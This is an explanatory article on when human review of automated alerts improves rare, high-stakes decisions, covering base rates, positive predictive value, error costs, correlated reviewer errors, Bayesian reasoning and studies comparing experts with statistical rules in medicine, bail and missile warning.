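# When does keeping a human in the loop improve rare, high-stakes judgments?

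## What would count as a person improving a rare, high-stakes judgment?

Militaries, hospitals, courts and screening programmes use automated systems to detect or predict events that are rare but very harmful. They often leave the final decision to a person, hoping that person will catch the system's mistakes. Sometimes this works, but in other settings the person changes nothing or overrules the system when it was right.

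Two examples show the range of these judgments. In June 1980, computer messages at the US Strategic Air Command showed 2, and then 200, submarine-launched missiles on their way. The sensors built to detect launches showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off further action (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). In early 2026, a program at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia read intensive-care patients' records every half hour and estimated each patient's risk of collapse, for instance through cardiac arrest. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues hid its alerts from staff during the test (*P-WIN deployment*, 2026). In ordinary use, a doctor or nurse who received an alert would decide whether the patient needed help immediately.

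The *event* is the rare, harmful occurrence that a system exists to detect or predict, such as a missile attack or a collapse. An *alert* is an automated signal that an event is happening or likely. *Human review* is a person's examination of an alert or score before anyone acts on it. *Human in the loop* means, more narrowly, that a system's output takes effect only after a person approves it, though many writers use the phrase more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields with different concerns: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses also serve as training data.

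### What the person is there to do

A person can approve, supervise or decide. An approver must consent before the system acts, which is "human in the loop" in the strict sense. A supervisor watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it, which is usually called "human *on* the loop". A decider makes the judgment, with a score only as advice, like a judge who sees a defendant's risk score before setting bail.

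Approving and supervising can look much the same on a screen. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a computer that carries out a suggestion only if the operator approves with one that carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. They call the approval a gate and the veto a switch. The difference matters most when the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing. Inaction at a gate blocks the response, so a false alert does no harm but a real event goes unanswered. With a switch, the response goes ahead whether or not the event is real. Doing nothing is therefore a choice with consequences, and in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include it among a supervisor's possible decisions in a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening.

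US military policy makes a similar distinction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and a human on the loop if operators can monitor and halt its engagements. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. These definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the underlying directive within 90 days.

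Baum and Laux would also consider a judge to be in the loop, since no ruling exists without one. The judge rules on every defendant, including those with low scores, and so has a chance to notice a danger that the score understates, whereas an approver who sees only alerts cannot catch an event that the system never flagged. Baum and Laux also point out that someone who clicks "approve" every time is formally in the loop but oversees nothing.

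### Four outcomes, and why most alerts are false

Every case ends in one of four ways: the system flags a real event (a true alert), flags a non-event (a false alert), does not flag a real event (a miss), or does not flag a non-event (a correct silence). Suppose a system examines a million cases, of which 100 are real events, and flags 95% of the events and 1% of everything else.

| | Event | No event | Total |
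|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alert | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 0.01%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that the system flags, 95%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-events that it flags, 1%. (Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.) What a reviewer holding an alert wants to know is something else, the *positive predictive value*: the share of alerts that turn out to be real events. It follows from the other three:

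positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

In the example, 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or 0.94%, even though the system catches 95% of events and flags only 1% of non-events. False alerts outnumber real ones because non-events are far more common than events. If the same system worked where the base rate was 1%, nearly half its alerts would be real.

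Plain accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. The system is right in 99.0% of the million cases, but a useless system that never raised an alert would score higher, at 99.99%.

The same thing happens with real tests. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test had almost 100% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had the virus at that time, so her chance of infection after the positive result was around 4%. They put the base rate of deterioration on general hospital wards at about 0.02 per patient per day. At that rate, with 99% sensitivity, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 4% cuts the positive predictive value from about two thirds to one third.

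Developers often report a different number, the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, warning scores in common use for adult inpatients have AUCs of 0.62 to 0.78 and often detect fewer than a quarter of events. The AUC fairly summarizes how well a score sorts cases, but it doesn't reflect the base rate, and it averages over every possible alert threshold, including ones no hospital would use.

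Romero-Brufau and colleagues use two sample scores to show that a higher AUC can come with more false alarms. The first score has an AUC of 0.93 and, at a sensitivity of 85%, a positive predictive value of about 11%, meaning that about 11% of its alerts are real. The second has an AUC of 0.88 and, at a sensitivity of 70%, a positive predictive value of about 30%. For every 100 patients, staff would answer 16 alerts a day with the first score and 6 with the second. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second score if it can accept missing more patients.

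### Putting a price on errors

Whether it can accept them depends on what each error costs. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set the cost of a missed event at 1 and express the cost of a false positive, meaning needless action in a case with no event, as a multiple *c* of that. The average cost of any way of deciding is then

average cost = share of cases that are missed events + *c* × share of cases that are false positives

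In the million-case example, the total harm is 5 + 9,999*c* from acting on every alert and 100 from ignoring them all. Acting is better if a missed event is more than about 105 times as bad as a false positive.

A children's ward probably meets that threshold, since a false positive takes a few minutes at a bedside and a miss may lead to a death. The same figures would be intolerable for missile warning, where acting on a false alert could mean launching nuclear weapons at a country that had not attacked. That is arguably at least as bad as failing to answer a real attack. So the case for a human reviewer is strongest where acting on a false alert does great harm, provided the reviewer can tell false alerts from real ones.

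Whether a change in people's performance counts as an improvement can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without advice from an AI system. With the advice, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, so they found 23 fewer overall. They also raised 71 fewer false positives, as specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In that set of images, the advice helped only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as bad as a false positive, and few patients would weigh the two errors that way.

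Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening. If 0.6% of women had cancer and the same percentages held, the advice would prevent about 500 false positives for each extra cancer missed, which could well reverse the verdict. But the percentages would probably not hold, because radiologists' specificity was already 98% when they first read these images in routine screening, leaving little room for advice to reduce false positives.

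### What to compare with what

Showing that human review improves decisions requires results from comparable cases for the system alone, the person alone, and both together. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100, a doctor in 70, and the two together in 80. A study that compared only the doctor with and without the system would show a gain of ten correct decisions, but using the system alone would add another ten.

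In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, where a person and an AI system together outperform the person alone, from synergy, where they outperform both the person alone and the system alone. They note that many studies test only for augmentation. That is reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But a test for augmentation cannot show that keeping the person improves on the system alone, which most defences of a human in the loop assume.

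The Philadelphia hospital trial has two of the three results. Over 90 days, there were 99 critical events among 1,005 patients. The program flagged 73% of them between 1 and 24 hours ahead. Staff, who met every twelve hours to name the patients they were most worried about, flagged 23%. However, 10% of the staff's flags were followed by an event, compared with 4% of the program's alerts. The comparison is a little unfair to the staff because they were also watching for risks outside the study's definition of an event, such as taking a fragile patient off a breathing tube. No clinician saw the alerts, so the trial cannot show how well staff would do with the program's help. They might have discarded most of the false alerts, or some of the true ones.

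Ben-Michael and colleagues come closer to the full comparison, with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signature. In randomly selected hearings, the judge also saw a risk score and its recommendation. The judge followed the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was visible, but the share of wrong decisions did not measurably change. The researchers also estimated that the recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judge about who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime, mostly because following them would have meant cash bail for people who posed no such risk.

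In that trial, as in most research of this kind, nobody could observe what a defendant who received cash bail would have done if released on a signature, so some errors stay hidden. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*. Randomisation partly solves it. The hearings with and without the score should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well on release. If the judge releases fewer of these people when the score is visible, the judge must be imposing bail on more of them, by the same amount. The researchers can therefore measure the change in needless bail without knowing which individuals it affected. The system alone is harder to assess because it never decided a case, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for that comparison.

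### Counting the alerts a reviewer dismisses

When events are rare, cases where a person caught a mistake are weak evidence that human review helps, though its defenders often cite them. A reviewer who dismissed all 10,094 alerts in the million-case example without reading them would correct 9,999 mistakes and be right more than 99% of the time, but would also dismiss all 95 real events. Distinguishing this reviewer from an excellent one requires checking how many of the true alerts each kept.

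Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, report both the errors that second readers corrected and those they introduced. A first reader, either a radiologist or an AI system, marked suspicious areas on mammograms. A second radiologist could then accept the marks, dismiss them or add new ones. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers dismissed 193 of 394 false positives and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 of 316 correct findings and added 55 false positives. Overall, misses fell from 52 to 45 and false positives from 394 to 256. These figures count readings, so the same cancer can appear several times.

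Both kinds of error fell, so the second readers improved on the first however the two are weighted. Quoting only the 193 would have overstated the reduction in false positives by 55 and left out the 13 dismissed findings. Every second reader had the first reader's marks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the marks helped. Well over a third of the women in it had cancer, a far higher share than in a screening population.

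Dismissed alerts are usually the hardest to count in routine practice, because a dismissal tends to end the investigation. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women through a German programme in which two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram. A panel discussed the 2,264 cases that any of the three had flagged and recalled 838 women, of whom 115 had breast cancer. The other 1,426 were not recalled and were counted as negative. The follow-up was too short to find cancers that surfaced later. The study's figure of 100% sensitivity for the three readers combined is therefore guaranteed, because it counts only the cancers that the process found.

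Some of the women such panels send home probably do have cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that mammograms a panel had discussed and dismissed carried higher odds of a later cancer diagnosis than those both radiologists had passed as negative. The higher odds mean that we cannot assume every dismissal was correct, but they do not give the panel's error rate, because some of those cancers may have been invisible or absent when the panel met. The missile alerts of 1980 offer no evidence of how often the same officers would have dismissed a real attack, because there was none.

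## How much can a second look add when the event is rare?

A person who reviews an alert serves as a second test, either passing the alert on for someone to act on or dismissing it. Simple arithmetic shows how much a reviewer of a given skill could add, even before anyone measures how skilled real reviewers are.

### The reviewer as a second test

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The million-case example contains 100 events and 999,900 non-events, so the odds that a randomly chosen case is an event are 1 to 9,999. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is among events than among non-events. For an alert in this example, it is 95% ÷ 1%, or 95. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

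odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of the first piece × likelihood ratio of the second piece, and so on

An alert therefore raises the odds of the event from 1:9,999 to about 1:105, which is equivalent to the positive predictive value of 0.94%.

Adding a reviewer who passes 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones raises the positive predictive value to 7.9%. The reviewer's approval has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it moves the odds that an alert is true to about 1 to 12. On average, 85.5 of the 95 true alerts get through, along with about 1,000 of the 9,999 false ones, so more than 90% of the alerts that get through are still false even though the reviewer judges 90% of all alerts correctly.

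Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a missed event is compared with a false positive. Compared with acting on every alert, review prevents about 9,000 false positives but misses 9.5 more real events, which is 947 false positives prevented for each event missed. Review is therefore better than acting on every alert only if a miss is less than about 947 times as bad as a false positive, and better than ignoring every alert if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad.

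Neither figure includes the reviewer's time. At five minutes each, 10,094 alerts would take about 840 hours, or nearly ten hours for each real event passed.

### Mistakes the reviewer shares with the system

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the reviewer and the system err independently. For example, it assumes that a reviewer who would pass 10% of ordinary non-events would also pass only 10% of the non-events that the system wrongly flagged. This is often too optimistic because the reviewer usually looks at the same scan, sensor reading or patient record as the system, and whatever caused the system's error may mislead the reviewer too. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that the reviewer and the system tend to make on the same cases.

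Suppose the reviewer still passes 90% of true alerts but now passes 60% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio of the reviewer's approval drops from 9 to 1.5, and most of the benefit disappears:

| | Real events acted on | False positives | Positive predictive value | Best policy if a miss is this many times as bad as a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 85.5 | 1,000 | 7.9% | 12 to 947 |
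| Reviewer with correlated errors | 85.5 | 5,999 | 1.4% | 70 to 421 |

The last column compares review with acting on every alert and with ignoring every alert. Correlated errors narrow the range at both ends because the reviewer wrongly dismisses as many real events as before but prevents fewer than half as many false positives.

They also limit what more reviewers can do. Suppose a reviewer passes 60% of false alerts because about 5,555 of them would convince anyone who looked at the same data, and the reviewer also passes 10% of the other 4,444. A second reviewer of the same kind would dismiss another 400 false alerts but also another 8.6 real events, lowering the positive predictive value from 1.41% to 1.36%. If all the errors were independent, the second reviewer would raise it from 7.9% to 43%.

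Checking a different kind of evidence helps more than having someone else review the same evidence. The launch sensors provided such a check in June 1980, when they showed nothing unusual. If such sensors detect 99% of real launches, and detect nothing 99% of the time when there is no launch, then a lack of detections cuts the odds of a real attack by a factor of 99. Likewise, a nurse who only rereads a patient's record will probably add much less than one who walks to the bedside and may notice something missing from the record.

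### Dismissing alerts and searching for missed events

A reviewer who sees only alerts cannot find missed events, so review can only lower the share of events caught, here from 95% to 85.5%. To raise that share, reviewers would have to search the 989,906 unflagged cases for the five missed events.

A reviewer with the same skill as before who examined all of these would, on average, find 4.5 of the five events and wrongly flag about 99,000 other cases, or 22,000 false positives for each event found. The real result would probably be worse. The system may have missed those events because their data looked normal, and a person reading the same data would then often miss them too.

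Searching for missed events is far more practical where events are common. Sossavi and colleagues studied a group of women with a high rate of cancer, in which second readers added fewer than three false positives for each missed cancer they found. Where events are rare, a search needs other information to narrow it. If worried relatives or a second sensor pointed to 1,000 unflagged cases containing two of the missed events, the same reviewer would on average find 1.8 of them and wrongly flag about 100 cases. That is roughly 55 false positives for each event found, which many hospitals would accept.

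### How likely must an event be before someone acts?

The break-even figures above follow from a general rule. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real. Acting does needless harm if there is no event, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. Not acting does harm if the event is real, so its average cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice if

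*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

The harm counted for each error here is the extra harm from making the wrong choice. For a missed missile attack, that is only the harm a response would have prevented. This may be much less than the total harm of the attack, because a retaliatory launch would not stop missiles already in flight.

The same alert can justify opposite policies. Suppose first that a hospital alert has the figures from the million-case example, and staff can respond with a precautionary blood test. If failing to test a patient who is about to collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a needless test, staff should test whenever the probability of collapse is above about 0.1%. For a flagged patient it is 0.94%, so they should test every flagged patient. An independent reviewer would not help, because 1 in 948 of the alerts the reviewer dismisses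 is real. That is about 0.105%, still slightly above the threshold, so those patients should be tested too.

Suppose a missile-warning alert has the same figures and the possible response is a nuclear launch. If a needless launch is as bad as failing to answer a real attack, the threshold for launching is 50%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%. The alert puts the probability of a real attack at 0.94%, and the reviewer's approval raises it to 7.9%, so nobody should launch whatever the reviewer decides. Reaching 50% would take evidence beyond the alert with a combined likelihood ratio of about 105, and this reviewer supplies only 9.

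Review can therefore improve the decision whether to act only if the probability is above the threshold when the reviewer approves a case and below it when the reviewer dismisses it. For the blood test, the probability is above the threshold after either verdict, and for the launch it is below the threshold after either.

In practice, though, there are options between launching and doing nothing. Checking another sensor takes little effort, so very weak evidence can justify it even when a launch would require very strong evidence. A reviewer who is useless as the final check on a launch may still be useful in deciding which alerts deserve a more extensive investigation.

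### When a valid test does worse than a constant guess

Clinical psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they used patterns of test answers and cut-off scores to help classify patients and choose their treatment. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that such a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They found it difficult or impossible to tell whether most of the tests in the literature met this standard.

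A test can be valid, in the sense that its results differ between people with and without a condition, and still be right less often than giving everyone the same answer. Suppose a test flags 80% of people with a condition and 10% of people without it. If half the people in a group have the condition, the test is right 85% of the time, while giving everyone the same answer is right 50% of the time. If only 5% have it, the test is right 89.5% of the time, while saying that nobody has it is right 95% of the time.

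False positives now outnumber true ones. A positive result is more likely to be right than wrong only when its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the condition. This test has a likelihood ratio of 8, which is enough when the odds are even but not when they are 19 to 1 against.

In the million-case example, never acting produces only 100 errors. Acting on every alert produces 10,004, and adding the independent reviewer still leaves about 1,014. To do better than never acting, it would take three such reviewers who err independently and must all approve an alert. That would leave about 41 errors, 31 of them missed events.

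Counting correct decisions treats a miss and a false positive as equally bad, which means setting the threshold for action at 50%. That may suit a missile launch, but it would be a bad rule for the blood test, where never testing anyone would be more accurate but would prevent no collapses. So a test that fails Meehl and Rosen's standard may still be worth using if there is reason to weigh misses more heavily than false positives.

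### How well do people reason about rare events?

The threshold rule is useful only to someone who knows roughly how likely an alert is to be real, and people are often badly wrong about this. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The correct answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and the most common answer was 95%.

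Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014, and 14 of 61 people (23%) answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The group included 24 senior doctors and 26 doctors in training, according to the emergency-medicine site Sinai EM. The samples are too small for the rise from 18% to 23% to be evidence of progress.

The question is a little unfair. It doesn't give the test's sensitivity, so the answer of 2% assumes that the test catches nearly everyone with the disease. Someone might also take "a false-positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false, which would make 95% the correct answer. But doctors struggle with more complete questions too. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, which reviews earlier research, reports that clinicians given the figures as probabilities correctly calculated the positive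 predictive value in only about 10% of cases, and often confused it with sensitivity.

This kind of mistake is usually called *base-rate neglect*, meaning that people give too little weight to how rare the event is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, found that this describes only some of the errors. They gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, each in two versions, and asked them to write down their reasoning. When the problems gave the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate as probabilities, 99 of the 433 answers repeated the sensitivity or came within five percentage points of it. Only 69 followed Bayes' rule. Another 39 multiplied the base rate by the sensitivity and stopped there, so they used the base rate but ignored the false positives.

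These two errors have opposite effects. In the million-case example, a reviewer who takes the sensitivity as the probability that an alert is correct gets 95%, which is about a hundred times too high, and would trust nearly every alert. A reviewer who multiplies the sensitivity by the base rate gets 0.0095%, which is about a hundred times too low, and would see little reason to act on any alert.

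Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also describe a shortcut that avoids both. If the event is rare, the sensitivity is high, and false alerts greatly outnumber true ones, the positive predictive value is roughly the base rate divided by the false-positive rate. For the Harvard question this gives 0.1% ÷ 5%, or 2%. For the million-case example it gives 1%, close to the actual 0.94%.

### Counting cases instead of multiplying percentages

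The Salzburg experiment mainly tested whether people reason better with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases that keep the base rate visible. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a typical example from breast cancer screening. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with positive mammograms, or 7.8%, have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so there is no need to multiply by it.

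Students in Salzburg used Bayes' rule correctly in 46% of answers when problems gave natural frequencies, compared with 16% when they gave probabilities. When part of the calculation was already done, the figures were 50% and 28%. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written reasoning were right. In a second study, with 15 students in Konstanz, changing "the probability is 1%" to "1% of women" made no difference. The benefit seems to come from the whole-number counts, and mentioning groups of people is not enough.

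Later research found smaller effects and much lower success rates. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 studies with 9,611 participants and estimated that 4% of people typically solve such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. Adding a diagram or other visual aid raised each figure by more than 20 percentage points. But results with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90% correct, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group or problem.

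Part of the variation comes from differences between people. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Habit may also matter. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people given natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation.

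Clear wording may matter more than whether a problem uses probabilities or natural frequencies. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments in which 4,909 adults attempted medical screening problems. In the first, 3.4% of participants answered correctly with probabilities and 1.0% with natural frequencies worded as in earlier studies, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure for natural frequencies rose to 11.2% with clearer wording, which stated which group each number belonged to and marked when one number was additional to another ("in addition to those 95 people"). The highest share of correct answers in any of the experiments was 27.6%.

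One of these experiments helps explain why the scores are so low. Participants first tried to calculate from a description how many women with a positive prenatal test were carrying a child with Down syndrome, and 10% got it right. Then they saw the same calculation written out, "12 out of (12 + 799)", and 87% got it right. So most people could do the arithmetic but couldn't tell from the description which calculation to do.

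An alert system given the local base rate could do the calculation for the reviewer and display "about 1 in 106 alerts like this one is real". The reviewer would still have to judge whether any other evidence is new and how far it should move that figure. If a worrying pattern on a scan contributed to the alert, for example, the reviewer should not count it again.

### Can training fix it?

Training can produce large gains, at least at first. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course that taught 160 gynaecologists to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. The share who could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had cancer rose from 21% before the course to 87% after it.

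It is less clear how long such gains last. In *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to one of two 15-minute videos. One taught them to draw a tree of counts, and the other taught them to put probabilities into a formula. Students answered 69% of multiple-choice questions correctly before the video, and both groups scored about 86% or 87% straight after it. A month later, the tree group scored 72% and the formula group 68%, so most of the improvement had gone. The questions differed each time, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

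Students with no earlier training in the subject seemed to retain the tree better than the formula. After a month, those taught the tree scored 75%, and those taught the formula scored 59%. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it needs to be replicated.

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, argue that researchers have focused too much on which format works best and too little on how people become good at Bayesian reasoning. They point out that training, diagrams and skill with numbers also improve answers to problems stated as probabilities. They propose studying how mathematically trained people solve such problems and using the results to teach others.

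People also judge probabilities better when they learn them from a series of cases than from a summary, as Sirota and colleagues note in reviewing earlier experiments. But participants in those experiments received feedback, and people who review alerts for rare events get little of it. Someone who handled 20 alerts a day in the million-case example would meet a real event about once every five working days, and might never learn which dismissed alerts were real. Long runs of false alerts can also make people more likely to miss a real event.

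## Are experts more accurate than statistical rules?

The calculations so far used an assumed level of reviewer skill. Researchers usually measure the skill of real experts by comparing their predictions with those of a *statistical rule*, a fixed formula or algorithm that turns recorded data into a prediction. In most of these comparisons, the rule does at least as well as the expert. But many of the comparisons involve fairly common outcomes, and few include an expert who has already seen the rule's prediction.

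### Two ways of combining the same data

Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with statistical rules in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a parole board has a prisoner's criminal record, test scores and notes from an interview. The board can discuss the file and form an overall impression. Or a clerk can give each item a fixed number of points and look up how often past prisoners with the same total broke their parole. Meehl called the first method clinical and the second statistical.

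Experts and statistical rules can use the same data. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) contrasts two ways of combining information, whatever its source. An interviewer's impression that a prisoner is hostile can go into a formula as a rating from 1 to 5. So if the rule is more accurate, human observation may still be useful, and the weakness may lie in how people weigh what they observe. A nurse who notices that a patient looks grey could improve a prediction by recording it, even if a formula then determines how much it counts.

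Meehl found 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with statistical methods. In all but one, the statistical method was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*).

### What 136 studies found

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They included 136 studies that compared human and mechanical predictions about people's health or behaviour, and left out subjects such as horse races and the weather. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were close.

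In the main analysis, the experts were clearly more accurate than the rule in only eight studies. They had more data than the rule in seven of those, but extra data may still have rarely led to a win. Across the whole set of studies, extra data did not help the experts. Access to an interview widened their deficit, perhaps because a conversation leaves a vivid impression that predicts little.

A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years. In the strictest sample, of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. The advantage was 17% for violent or criminal behaviour, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. Ægisdóttir and colleagues still called the evidence for statistical methods "not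 overwhelming". They also found a smaller gap when clinicians knew the base rate, which is some support for showing reviewers how often similar alerts turn out to be real.

It is less clear why rules do better. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues suggest that rules might direct attention to the right facts, give each fact a suitable weight or reduce the influence of first impressions, but say that nobody has adequately tested these explanations on predictions of offending. The right review process depends on the explanation. A checklist might be enough if experts mainly overlook relevant facts, but they may need a formula if they weigh the facts badly.

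### Predicting violence and reoffending

Courts and hospitals rely on predictions of violence when they decide whether to detain or release someone. In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most a third of the time. Two years later, in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the American Psychiatric Association cited the early research in urging the US Supreme Court to bar psychiatrists from testifying about long-term dangerousness, but the court refused.

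Monahan's figure of a third is a positive predictive value, the share of people predicted to be violent who became violent. It should therefore be compared with the base rate, not with a coin toss. If one person in ten becomes violent, picking people at random would be right one time in ten. Douglas Mossman reanalysed the early research in 1994 and concluded that clinicians could distinguish violent from non-violent patients modestly better than chance.

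Hundreds of studies of risk assessment cite the meta-analyses by Grove and Ægisdóttir in support of structured tools, but each meta-analysis included ten or fewer studies of offending. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined 46 studies behind nine earlier reviews and judged 41 to be at high risk of bias. Some flaws favoured the statistical rules. For example, researchers often tested a model on the same people they had used to build it, which makes any model look better than it is. In Mossman's analysis, models had an average AUC of 0.89 on their original samples and 0.71 on new ones.

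Other flaws made the experts look worse. Only about a third of the studies recorded an expert's explicit judgment of risk. Many others inferred it from legal decisions, but a judge may release someone for reasons that have little to do with risk, such as a full jail. The experts' predictions could also change the outcome. If a clinician expects violence and arranges closer supervision that prevents it, the prediction counts as a mistake. Researchers calculated the statistical scores only for research, so those scores didn't affect the outcome.

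Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, addressed the lack of direct comparisons by pooling 31 studies that tested both methods, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgment did. The result held after accounting for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome. This is much better evidence than the older reviews provide that the tools predict reoffending more accurately than unaided experts do.

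Feedback may explain one well-known exception. In 2018, Dressel and Farid asked untrained people recruited online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, but they learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right. In a new study in 2020, Lin and colleagues found that tools significantly outperformed people who received no feedback. Clinicians seldom receive feedback on their predictions, and never within seconds.

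Published results for the tools can also overstate their accuracy. According to Palo Alto University, a 2013 meta-analysis found that studies by a tool's designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. A hospital or court choosing a tool should therefore look for independent tests on people similar to those it assesses.

### Where doctors hold their own

Doctors diagnosing patients do much better against statistical rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, appendicitis and broken ankles. It compares how many patients each method cleared and what share of those patients had the disease. Across 46 comparisons, this share of missed diagnoses was similar in 36, lower for the rule in 2 and higher for the rule in 8. In 9 of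 the 36 with similar shares, the rule gave fewer false positives. No rule had both fewer misses and fewer false positives than the doctors.

Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between doctors and rules come from where each sets its threshold. If a rule's designers choose a low threshold to avoid missing disease, the rule will flag more healthy people than a doctor who acts only on stronger evidence, even if both are equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones. In that case, the choice between them depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false positive.

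Several things could explain why doctors look better here than experts do in the wider research. Doctors were diagnosing a condition the patient already had, whereas a parole board has to predict behaviour over months or years. The doctors had often examined the patient, and many filled in a structured form that may have improved their judgment. The studies were also of poor quality, and 27 of the 31 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two areas. One common weakness probably favoured the rules, though, because researchers applying a rule to old records may have known the final diagnosis.

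Some studies probably overstated the doctors' skill. In two of the three studies of foot and ankle injuries, the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, flagged more patients than the doctors did. But the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, or that they could order one later, so they risked little by judging that a bone was not broken. In a French randomised trial where the doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, doctors using their own judgment X-rayed 99.6% of patients, compared with 79% under the rules. An expert's performance in a study can therefore be a poor predictor of what they will do when a mistake could hurt someone.

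### Do these results apply to rare events?

Grove and colleagues acknowledged that research had not examined the consequences of different errors, that many of the outcomes were common, and that statistical models are often weak predictors too. All three points matter for rare events, where a method can be highly accurate overall and still miss most of them.

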